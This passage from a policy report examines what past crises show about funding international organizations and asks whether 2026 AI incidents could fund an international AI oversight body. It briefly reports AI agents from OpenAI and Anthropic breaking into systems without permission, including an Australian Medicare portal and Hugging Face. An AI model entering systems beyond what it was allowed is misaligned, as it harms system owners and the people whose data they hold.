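The last column is the least reliable because some of its figures are shares of what donors pledged and others are shares of what an organization requested. The Pandemic Fund's 84% therefore doesn't show that its donors were more dependable than ICAO's.

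### What research on disasters finds

Studies of natural disasters cover hundreds or thousands of events. Most are about which governments send aid to an affected country, so they apply only indirectly to organizations' budgets, but they give some idea of what leads a government to give money.

Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied about 5,000 disasters between 1968 and 2002. The American foreign disaster office sent relief after 19% of them. To measure the effect of television coverage, they looked at whether other news was competing for airtime. Severe disasters attract both coverage and aid, so simply comparing disasters that made the news with those that didn't would exaggerate the effect. The Olympic Games don't change how much damage a flood does in another country, but a disaster during the Games was about 5 percentage points less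 likely to appear on the evening news and 6 points less likely to receive American relief.

They estimate from such differences that news coverage raises the chance of relief by about 70 percentage points for disasters that make the news only when little else is happening. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be as low as 20 points. The average effect across all disasters is at most 16 points, because the worst disasters get relief even without coverage and most small ones never get it.

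Two other studies looked at whether donors follow each other. *Determinants of International Emergency Aid* (Fink and Redaelli, 2009) covers more than 400 disasters. Donors may give to the same disaster because they follow each other or because each responds to the same suffering, so the study uses the distance between each donor and the disaster to separate the two explanations. *The Speed of Aid* (Fuchs and Siewers, 2025) tracks the daily decisions of 43 donor countries after 516 sudden disasters between 2000 and 2022.

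| Change | Effect on the chance that a donor gives aid, in percentage points | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many deaths | +10 | Eisensee and Strömberg |
| One standard deviation more deaths | About +25 | Fink and Redaelli |
| One standard deviation more people affected | +10 to +13 | Fink and Redaelli |
| News coverage of a borderline disaster | About +70 | Eisensee and Strömberg |
| Another major donor takes part | +15 to +30 | Fink and Redaelli |
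| Another donor commits within the previous three days | +0.3 a day, from under 1 a day | Fuchs and Siewers |

The number of deaths matters in both studies that measured it, but news coverage also depends on the type of disaster. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a drought must kill 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. More recently, Fetzer and Garg (2025) analyzed 135 million articles from 466 news sources and found a similar bias, with foreign coverage favouring earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme heat.

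Donors' own interests matter too, although researchers disagree about how much. Drury, Olson and Van Belle (2005) concluded that politics was the most important influence on American disaster aid between 1964 and 1995, especially on whether to give any. Fink and Redaelli found that donors favoured oil exporters, nearby countries and former colonies. The journal version, Fink and Redaelli (2011), reports the same biases in a smaller set of 270 disasters. Eisensee and Strömberg, by contrast, found that a formal alliance with the United States made no significant difference. But their method controls for stable differences between countries, so it could detect only the effect of an alliance that began or ended.

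*Natural Disasters and Foreign Aid Allocation* (Arezki, Camara and colleagues, 2026) estimates, from data on 20 donor governments and 189 recipients, that donors commit about 69% more aid to a country in a year when a disaster strikes it. The increase is largest in that year and is no longer detectable after about five years. The 69% estimate needs some caution because aid was also higher before disasters struck, which the researchers suggest is because disasters tend to cluster in the same places and periods.

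They also found no evidence that donors paid out their commitments faster after a disaster. After the 2010 Haiti earthquake, donors pledged $9.9 billion, then cancelled a sizable share and paid only half of the rest in the first two years.

### Harm, mandates and plans

Seven features of a crisis seem likely to predict whether money follows. The first is harm to the largest payers, though this seems to affect the amount more than whether any money comes. The financial crisis and COVID-19 hurt all of them and brought the largest sums, and WHO's emergency fund recovered far more of its spending on COVID-19 than on Ebola. But the Ghouta attack did no direct harm to the governments that paid to remove Syria's chemical weapons. The September 2001 attacks struck ICAO's largest payer and brought the organization only $3.9 million a year. Fukushima was a disaster for Japan, one of the IAEA's largest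 payers, and the agency's dues did not rise. Governments that a crisis harms also have damage to repair at home, which competes with what they might give abroad.

An organization that already has a mandate can start work sooner. The IMF could lend under its existing rules, and the OPCW could act in Syria once the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. However, ICAO raised money for mandatory security audits after the September 2001 attacks although it had none before, and the IAEA received little money after either reactor accident although it already had a safety mandate.

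A broader comparison also suggests that the size of an organization's secretariat matters more than its mandate. *COVID-19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2021) examined what 75 organizations did between March and June 2020. Twenty-two did nothing or only issued statements, 35 used their existing tools, and 18 took on new tasks or created new tools. Organizations responsible for badly affected fields, such as health and trade, were no more likely to expand than others, but those with large secretariats were, perhaps because they could reassign staff and draft proposals quickly. In a post on the LSE COVID-19 blog, Debre and Dijkstra add that formal authority mattered little compared with the capacity to respond. Their study measures tasks and tools rather than budgets, so some of the 18 may have expanded without receiving extra money.

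Few organizations had a costed plan before their crisis, so it is hard to test whether having one helps. The best example is WHO's proposal for an emergency fund, which was already four years old when members acted on it after Ebola. It probably saved time in 2015, but it had raised nothing by itself. The OPCW got money to destroy Syria's chemicals before it could say what the work would cost. The ACT-Accelerator had a detailed budget and a formula for dividing the cost among donors, but donors left most of its second request unfunded.

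In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. The economics blog Marginal Revolution (2021) quotes their estimate that $1 of preparedness is worth about $15 in avoided damage. If voters elsewhere behave the same way, governments will tend not to fund an organization's plans until a disaster makes them popular with voters.

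### Cheap instruments, leaders and major powers

Several responses were fast because they cost contributors little. The IMF's lenders expected their money back, and the IAEA's transfer to nuclear safety after Fukushima added nothing to its total budget. But donors also paid for the Chernobyl arch and most of the ACT-Accelerator's work with grants, which cost them a great deal. The IMF quota reform cost most governments' budgets nothing but still took more than seven years, because it changed how many votes each country had.

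Governments can also respond to a crisis with a cheap measure instead of more money. After Chernobyl, they agreed on two conventions within five months but kept the IAEA's budget flat in real terms. After the discoveries in Iraq, they widened inspectors' powers, expecting the new system to pay for itself. In both cases, governments could show that they had acted without paying higher dues. A cheap measure makes a response more likely, but it may leave the organization with more work and no more money.

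The research most strongly supports the idea that one state's aid leads others to give. Fuchs and Siewers found that other governments follow a country's "lead donor", the government that usually has the strongest aid ties with it, more than they follow ordinary donors. Developed and democratic donors can probably lead more easily, since Fuchs and Klann (2012) found in *Emergency Aid 2.0* that they committed emergency aid significantly faster. An organization can sometimes start the process itself. Dellmuth and Rost report in *How United Nations humanitarian funds can unlock more aid* that UN humanitarian money can prompt aid from individual governments.

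Japan took the lead at the IMF in 2008, offering $100 billion before anyone else, and the United States helped secure the IAEA's increase in 2003. But American leadership achieved much less in 2009, when President Obama supported an 11% increase for the IAEA and members granted 2.7% in real terms. Germany has given far more than any other donor to WHO's emergency fund, but too few others have followed. The research on donors following a leader is also of limited use here, because Fuchs and Siewers found that the effect comes from aid between governments, not aid through international organizations. Some donors were protecting their exports to the affected country, a motive that hardly applies to paying inspectors' salaries.

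Agreement among major powers helped bring in money for Syria in 2013 and at the G20 summit in 2009, but budgets can grow without it and don't always grow with it. The Security Council agreed on disarming Iraq in 1991, but the IAEA's regular budget did not grow in real terms the next year. The OPCW's attribution budget passed easily although Russia and China voted against it, and WHO's second increase in dues went through after the United States announced its withdrawal. Disagreement does the most damage where one government can block a decision alone, as Russia did when it ended the joint UN–OPCW investigation and as the United States can over IMF quotas.

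### A second crisis

Increases in dues have tended to follow a second shock. The IAEA's members raised theirs twelve years after the discoveries in Iraq, when North Korea and Iran were also in the news. WHO's members raised dues by 3% after Ebola and agreed to a much larger increase after COVID-19. ICAO's members moved the last of the audit plan into the regular budget the year after the attempted bombing of an airliner bound for Detroit.

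A second crisis would plausibly help, because it is harder to dismiss as a freak event and officials already know what the organization lacks. But the pattern could be partly coincidence, since another crisis will almost certainly occur while an organization waits a decade for money, whether or not it influences the vote. The IMF's loans did not require a second crisis. Fukushima was the second catastrophic reactor accident in 25 years, and it brought the IAEA a few years of donations but no increase in dues.

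### Crises that brought little or nothing

The influenza pandemic of 2009 reached nearly every country, including all of WHO's largest contributors. WHO had a clear mandate and, by 2011, a costed proposal, but its members turned the proposal down. The fund that WHO had created after the pandemic was almost empty by the end of 2014. The pandemic had been milder than many governments feared, and it coincided with a recession in which they were cutting spending at home.

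Chernobyl is harder to explain, since everyone considered the accident serious. Fallout reached several of the IAEA's largest contributors, the agency already worked on reactor safety, and governments on both sides of the Cold War agreed on the new conventions. Yet dues stayed flat in real terms. Harm, a mandate and agreement among major powers were therefore not enough together to raise them. One thing missing was a large contributor willing to break with zero real growth to fund safety work.

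Some crises get no money for reasons that have little to do with their severity. Eisensee and Strömberg describe a storm in India in May 1999 that killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta, and American television networks covered the shooting instead of the storm. The US ambassador did not declare a disaster, so the victims got no American relief. About a year earlier, on a quieter news day, the networks covered a similar storm in India that killed 250 people and affected 40,000, and relief followed. Two storms are weak evidence, but the statistical results for the full sample point the same way.

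### How far the pattern can be trusted

The 16 rows of the comparison cover only eight crises, and five of the rows concern COVID-19. The seven features, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, so these few cases can't separate their effects. The features also tend to occur together. In 2009, large payers were frightened, and the IMF had a mandate, a cheap instrument, a leading lender and the G20's agreement. Nobody can say whether governments would still have promised $500 billion if one of these had been missing.

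The selection of cases is a more serious problem. Nearly all the cases are in the table because governments responded visibly, even if only with a plan or a treaty. Crises after which nobody asked an international organization to do anything leave few records, so the table makes a response look more common than it is. The disaster studies avoid much of this bias by starting from a list of disasters, most of which received no American relief. A similar list of industrial accidents, epidemics and weapons discoveries would give a fairer test.

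Judging some features after the event also creates a bias, because it is easy to call a government a leader when others followed it and to forget governments that nobody followed. Harm is easier to judge fairly because people can count deaths or losses without knowing how much money came.

Even the larger studies use data from before the second Trump administration froze nearly all American foreign aid; Fuchs and Siewers' data end in 2022. The United States provided 36% of rich countries' emergency aid in 2002 and was the most active donor in Fink and Redaelli's sample. It has usually been the first donor to respond to a crisis, but that may no longer be true, and there is little evidence yet on whether other donors will take its place.

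## Whether an AI incident could bring comparable money

In 2026 several AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into computer systems without permission. In June an agent from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, got into a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Models from Anthropic, another American developer, caused similar incidents during tests. By early December governments had promised new money to national agencies, especially in Britain, but apparently none to an international one.

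### What governments did

The most prominent responses cost taxpayers almost nothing. On 29 September President Trump and leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary accord under which the companies would police themselves. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor them. The United States and China also agreed that month to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

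Australia plans to legislate in response to the Medicare breach. The public learned of the breach in September, and The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system database* (2026) reported that month that new AI laws could begin in 2027. On 10 November the government accepted all the recommendations of its inquiry. It will require companies to report incidents and will create an AI safety authority that can test models and impose heavy fines, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. The announcement came five months after the breach but only about two months after the public learned of it. OpenAI says it found out in August. Months can therefore pass after an AI incident before any government starts work on a response.

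The United Kingdom has promised the most money. Its AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models before release, got £240 million in the government's 2025 spending plans, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. An opinion column, Mint's *AI oversight*, puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million. On 24 October 2026, about three and a half months after the Hugging Face break-in, the government promised the institute another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists this among four security programmes that total £415 million.

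| Country | Recipient | Before | Promised or proposed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | £120 million more | Part of the October budget package |
| United Kingdom | Work against biological threats | New programme | £165 million | Same |
| United Kingdom | Two cyber defence programmes | New programmes | £130 million | Same |
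| United States | Federal centre for testing AI | About $10 million a year | $28 million for 2027, or $100 million a year for 2027–2029 | A budget request and a House bill |
| Australia | AI safety authority | None | No sum announced | Bill due in 2027 |

It is unclear how much of the British money resulted from the incidents. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* presents the announcement in the context of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, but the Treasury's statement does not mention them. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Officials can hardly have put the package together in two days, and the annual budget was due on 28 October anyway. The incidents probably made the sum easier to defend, and perhaps larger.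 The Treasury does not say how many years the £120 million covers, but if it covers three, it adds about 60% to the institute's annual budget.

In the United States, proposals for more money came before the July incident. The federal testing centre, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from members of Congress, the centre received $10 million of the $55 million NIST got for AI work. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), from June, already included a request to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million.

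The House bill has a similar history. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a committee approved a bill to put the centre into law and authorize its funding. The figure of $100 million a year comes from a Russian newspaper report of 24 November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The House still had not passed the bill by then. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, quotes the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, calling the process "frustratingly slow".

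Senators were concerned that AI models could exploit unknown software flaws at banks. In a spending bill they released in November, they asked the Treasury Department to brief them within 180 days but left its cybersecurity account at $59 million, as MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports.

### International bodies that could receive money

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to assess the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks, and its members took up their posts in 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes their first report, published on 1 July, days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. The Assembly asked the secretary-general to support the panel within existing resources. The panel's secretariat therefore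 competes for money with the UN's other work while the UN is cutting posts and short of cash.

A panel of this kind does not need much money. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, relies on thousands of unpaid scientists. In December 2026 its members approved a budget of about 10 million Swiss francs ($11.7 million), according to La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*. Members fought over even that sum. Countries that wanted to delay the next reports first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the work, but they gave way to a coalition from five continents after China changed sides. A government that dislikes the likely findings of an AI panel could also try to limit the panel's work through its budget.

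The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects reports of AI incidents and could expand that work quickly. Its members pay dues, and governments also give it voluntary contributions. But China is not a member, so the OECD could not easily investigate an incident at a Chinese company.

National AI safety and security institutes also compare methods for testing models through an international network launched in 2024. Each government pays for its own institute, and the network appears to have no pooled budget. Its work therefore depends on a few unequal national budgets. The British institute gets about eight times as much as the American one.

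The UN secretary-general has also proposed a global fund for AI, with a target of up to $3 billion in voluntary contributions. The fund would help developing countries build skills and get access to computing power. Donors might well support it, but it would not pay for anyone to test models or investigate incidents.

### Applying the seven features

The 2026 incidents did limited harm to the largest payers. OpenAI says it found no evidence that its agent had reached patients' records in Australia. The PHP flaws disrupted more countries at once, but the main harm seems to have been closed websites and urgent repairs. By contrast, governments were responding to deaths after the Ghouta attack and COVID-19.

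The comparison is weakest on mandates. The IAEA could send inspectors to Iraq and the OPCW could send them to Syria, but no international body has a legal right to enter an AI company and examine its models. The UN panel can assess published evidence, and the national institutes depend on their countries' laws or the companies' cooperation for access. An international investigator would need legal powers before it could use much money, and IAEA members took six years after the discoveries in Iraq just to agree on the text of a stronger inspection agreement.

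There does not seem to be a costed plan for an international response either, though national agencies had plans of their own. Congress already had the American request for $28 million when the July incident happened, and the British institute had a budget, staff and a list of work that more money could expand.

Governments have many inexpensive ways to respond to an AI incident, which probably makes it less likely that one would bring international organizations more money. An accord that companies enforce themselves lets a government show that it has acted, much as the two conventions did after Chernobyl.

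Britain is the most plausible leader because it has the largest institute and is willing to pay, though so far it has spent the new money at home. The United States hosts the companies involved in the best-known incidents, but its testing centre has had no permanent head for months and has stopped publishing its research.

The major powers agree only in part. The United States and China have agreed to talk, but they are also competing over the chips that train AI models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push from both American parties for stricter limits on chip sales to China. The bill that funds the Commerce Department would also put money into that rivalry, with $414.2 million for the bureau that controls exports of sensitive technology, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies,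 2027*. That is about 41 times what the testing centre gets, although the bureau covers much more than AI.

Only the last feature, a second crisis, is clearly present, because several incidents occurred within months in 2026. But at the IAEA and WHO, the increases that followed second shocks came years after the first shocks.

On this reading, an international AI body would have struggled to get money in 2026 even if it had existed.

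### A body with $50 million a year

Suppose governments had already created such a body, with a budget of $50 million a year paid entirely from members' dues. That would be about four times the sum agreed for the IPCC but less than the British institute's budget of almost $90 million. Now suppose an incident happens, and the body gets money in one of the ways other organizations did.

An increase like the IAEA's would raise the body's budget by 10% over four years, from $50 million to $55 million, in equal steps of $1.25 million. The body would receive an extra $12.5 million in total over those four years, and an extra $5 million a year after that. But the IAEA's first new money arrived 12½ years after the discoveries in Iraq.

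With gifts like ICAO's, the body asks donors for $5 million a year for five years, about the same share of its budget as ICAO requested. If 57% arrives, it gets $2.85 million a year, or $14.25 million in total. Counting gifts tied to particular projects, ICAO received about 75% of what it had suggested. At that rate, the body would get $3.75 million a year. The money starts within about ten months and may stop after five years.

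With WHO-type dues, members approve two 20% increases, which raise the budget to $60 million four years after the incident and to $72 million two years after that.

| Route | First money | Extra per year once complete | Extra over the first ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA-type dues | After 12½ years | $5.0 million | Nothing |
| ICAO-type gifts | After about 10 months | $2.85 million for five years | $14.25 million |
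| WHO-type dues | After 4 years | $22 million | $108 million |
| WHO-type dues, but a member that owes 22% leaves when the second increase begins | After 4 years | $6.2 million | $45 million |

The third row makes the WHO route look better than it is, for two reasons. First, its figures ignore inflation, whereas the IAEA's increase was in real terms. If prices rise 3% a year, $72 million in the seventh year buys what $60.3 million bought at the time of the incident, so the real gain is 21% rather than 44%. Second, WHO got only about a fifth of its core budget from dues. If the AI body got 22% of its $50 million from dues, raising them by 44% would add only $4.8 million a year.

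If one expert costs $250,000 a year, including travel and office costs, the completed IAEA-type increase would pay for 20 experts, the ICAO-type gifts for 11, and the WHO-type increase for 88 if nobody leaves. Testing large models also takes a lot of computing, and paying for it would leave money for fewer experts.

Britain pledged $161 million to its own institute in October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This is more than any of the four routes would bring the international body in ten years.

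### Would a more serious incident open budgets?

The incidents of 2026 may be a poor guide to what governments would do after a disaster. The cases that brought large sums quickly involved either mass deaths or a threat to the economies of the largest contributors. An AI system that shut down hospitals or payment networks in several rich countries could cause both, and funding would not depend on television coverage, as it can for distant emergencies. Officials also know that such an accident is possible, which was less true of the sudden collapse of Lehman Brothers.

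Politicians would have reason to act. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of American voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The newly elected Democratic majorities in Congress want to investigate AI companies, and House members from both parties have formed a caucus that plans to assess incidents as they happen. AI companies might not resist. OpenAI has asked for more money for the American testing centre, and OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting of incidents.

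But the money might not go abroad. In an emergency, governments usually pay whoever can start work soonest, and for AI that is a national agency. Such agencies can also handle company secrets and intelligence that a government would not share with an international staff. Voters who are afraid of attacks on hospitals in their own country will want protection there. After Fukushima, too, governments paid for much of the safety work at home. Likewise, in the 2026 figures, all £415 million of the British security money went to national programmes.

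Rivalry between China and the United States could block funding. If a Chinese system caused the incident, Beijing would be unlikely to accept investigators paid mainly by Western governments, and Washington would probably be as unwilling if the system were American. Russia used its Security Council veto to end the joint investigation into chemical attacks in Syria. It might also be unclear whether a person, a company's mistake or the AI system itself was responsible, which would give a government that wanted to refuse money a respectable reason. Experts also disagree about the underlying risk. *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, in The Straits Times, reports that some members of the UN panel have warned against such language.

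National funding can still help other countries. The British institute wants to build a shared scientific understanding and develop technical standards, and other countries could use its results without paying. It would then resemble the outside laboratories that analyzed the IAEA's environmental samples. But countries that distrust Britain or have no institute of their own would have no say in what it tests.

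A serious AI incident would therefore most likely bring a large budget increase for national agencies and a small, earmarked one for an international body. A disaster that crossed many borders and frightened both the US and Chinese governments could bring much more, but the large contributors have all been that frightened at once in only one or two recorded cases.

### Charging the AI companies

The organizations in the earlier cases could not charge the industries they worked on for their new tasks. AI companies could pay for some of the work through a levy (a compulsory charge). The US nuclear regulator already recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it oversees. On a smaller scale, makers of flu vaccines, drugs and tests have paid WHO about $28 million a year since 2012 for pandemic preparedness. In return, they can use the virus samples that WHO's network of laboratories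 collects.

A levy on companies with combined revenue of $50 billion would be manageable, since a rate of 0.1% would raise $50 million, the whole budget of the body in the illustration. The income would grow with the industry, and governments would not have to weigh funding for inspectors against domestic spending, such as hospitals, each year. Companies would also bear part of the cost of the risks they create.

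The hardest part of a levy on AI companies would be collecting it. An international organization cannot tax a company, so the governments where the companies are based would have to collect the money and pass it on. For most of the leading developers, that means the United States or China. Congress could then hold up the whole arrangement, as it can with the IMF's quotas. WHO could ask manufacturers for money partly because it controlled something they needed. An AI body would need something similar, such as a test result that governments require before a company can sell a model in their markets.

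Depending on a few companies could be worse than depending on a few governments. If one company provided 40% of the body's revenue, the body would lose all of that if the company left or went bankrupt, compared with the 22% of dues that WHO lost when the United States left. Fines are even less suitable as a regular source of income. Australia's new authority will be able to impose them, but an agency that relied on fines would run short of money whenever companies followed the rules.

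Critics would also question the body's independence. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleges that the UN panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it assesses. A compulsory charge at a fixed rate is safer than a gift because a company cannot reduce it when it dislikes a finding. The money should also go into a common account that governments control.

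The British government is providing £100 million for a new biosecurity laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million between them. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that the companies will contribute services such as computing, credits for using their models and technical support, not cash. These are useful to a laboratory that wants to use AI against disease. They would suit an inspectorate much less, because it needs to pay its own staff and should not rely on the companies it inspects for its tools.

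### Agreeing on a plan beforehand

Governments could settle much of this before a serious incident. Xinhua reports that the UN panel warned that conclusive evidence may come only when it is too late to use it. A plan costs little to write, and governments could draw on the earlier cases to decide what to put in it.

- A price for the first year of work, with a short list of tasks that cannot wait. The OPCW had to appeal for money before it could say what destroying Syria's chemicals would cost.
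- An open account and a standard agreement for donors. ICAO could start quickly because its trust fund already existed.
- An agreed share for each government, with a realistic allowance for those that do not pay. To collect $5 million when only 57% arrives, the body must ask for about $8.8 million, or 75% more than it needs. The ACT-Accelerator added only 20%.
- A small cash reserve and a named official who can release it. WHO's emergency fund works this way.
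- A date on which members will vote on moving lasting work into dues. ICAO's members set no date and took until 2011.

The plan would also have to define an incident. A rule based on the number of deaths or size of losses would be easy to check but could release the money too late, as happened with the World Bank's pandemic insurance. An official would decide faster, but governments might accuse the official of taking sides. A sensible compromise would let the official release a small first sum alone and require a vote for anything larger.

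Plans often fail to bring in money, as WHO's 2011 proposal for an emergency fund and the ACT-Accelerator's formula did. Governments may also be reluctant to commit to an organization that does not yet exist, and negotiating each country's share could take years that they would rather spend on national agencies. These are good reasons to start small. The OECD or the network of national institutes could host the account and the list of tasks without a new treaty, although China would probably want any larger arrangement to run through the UN.
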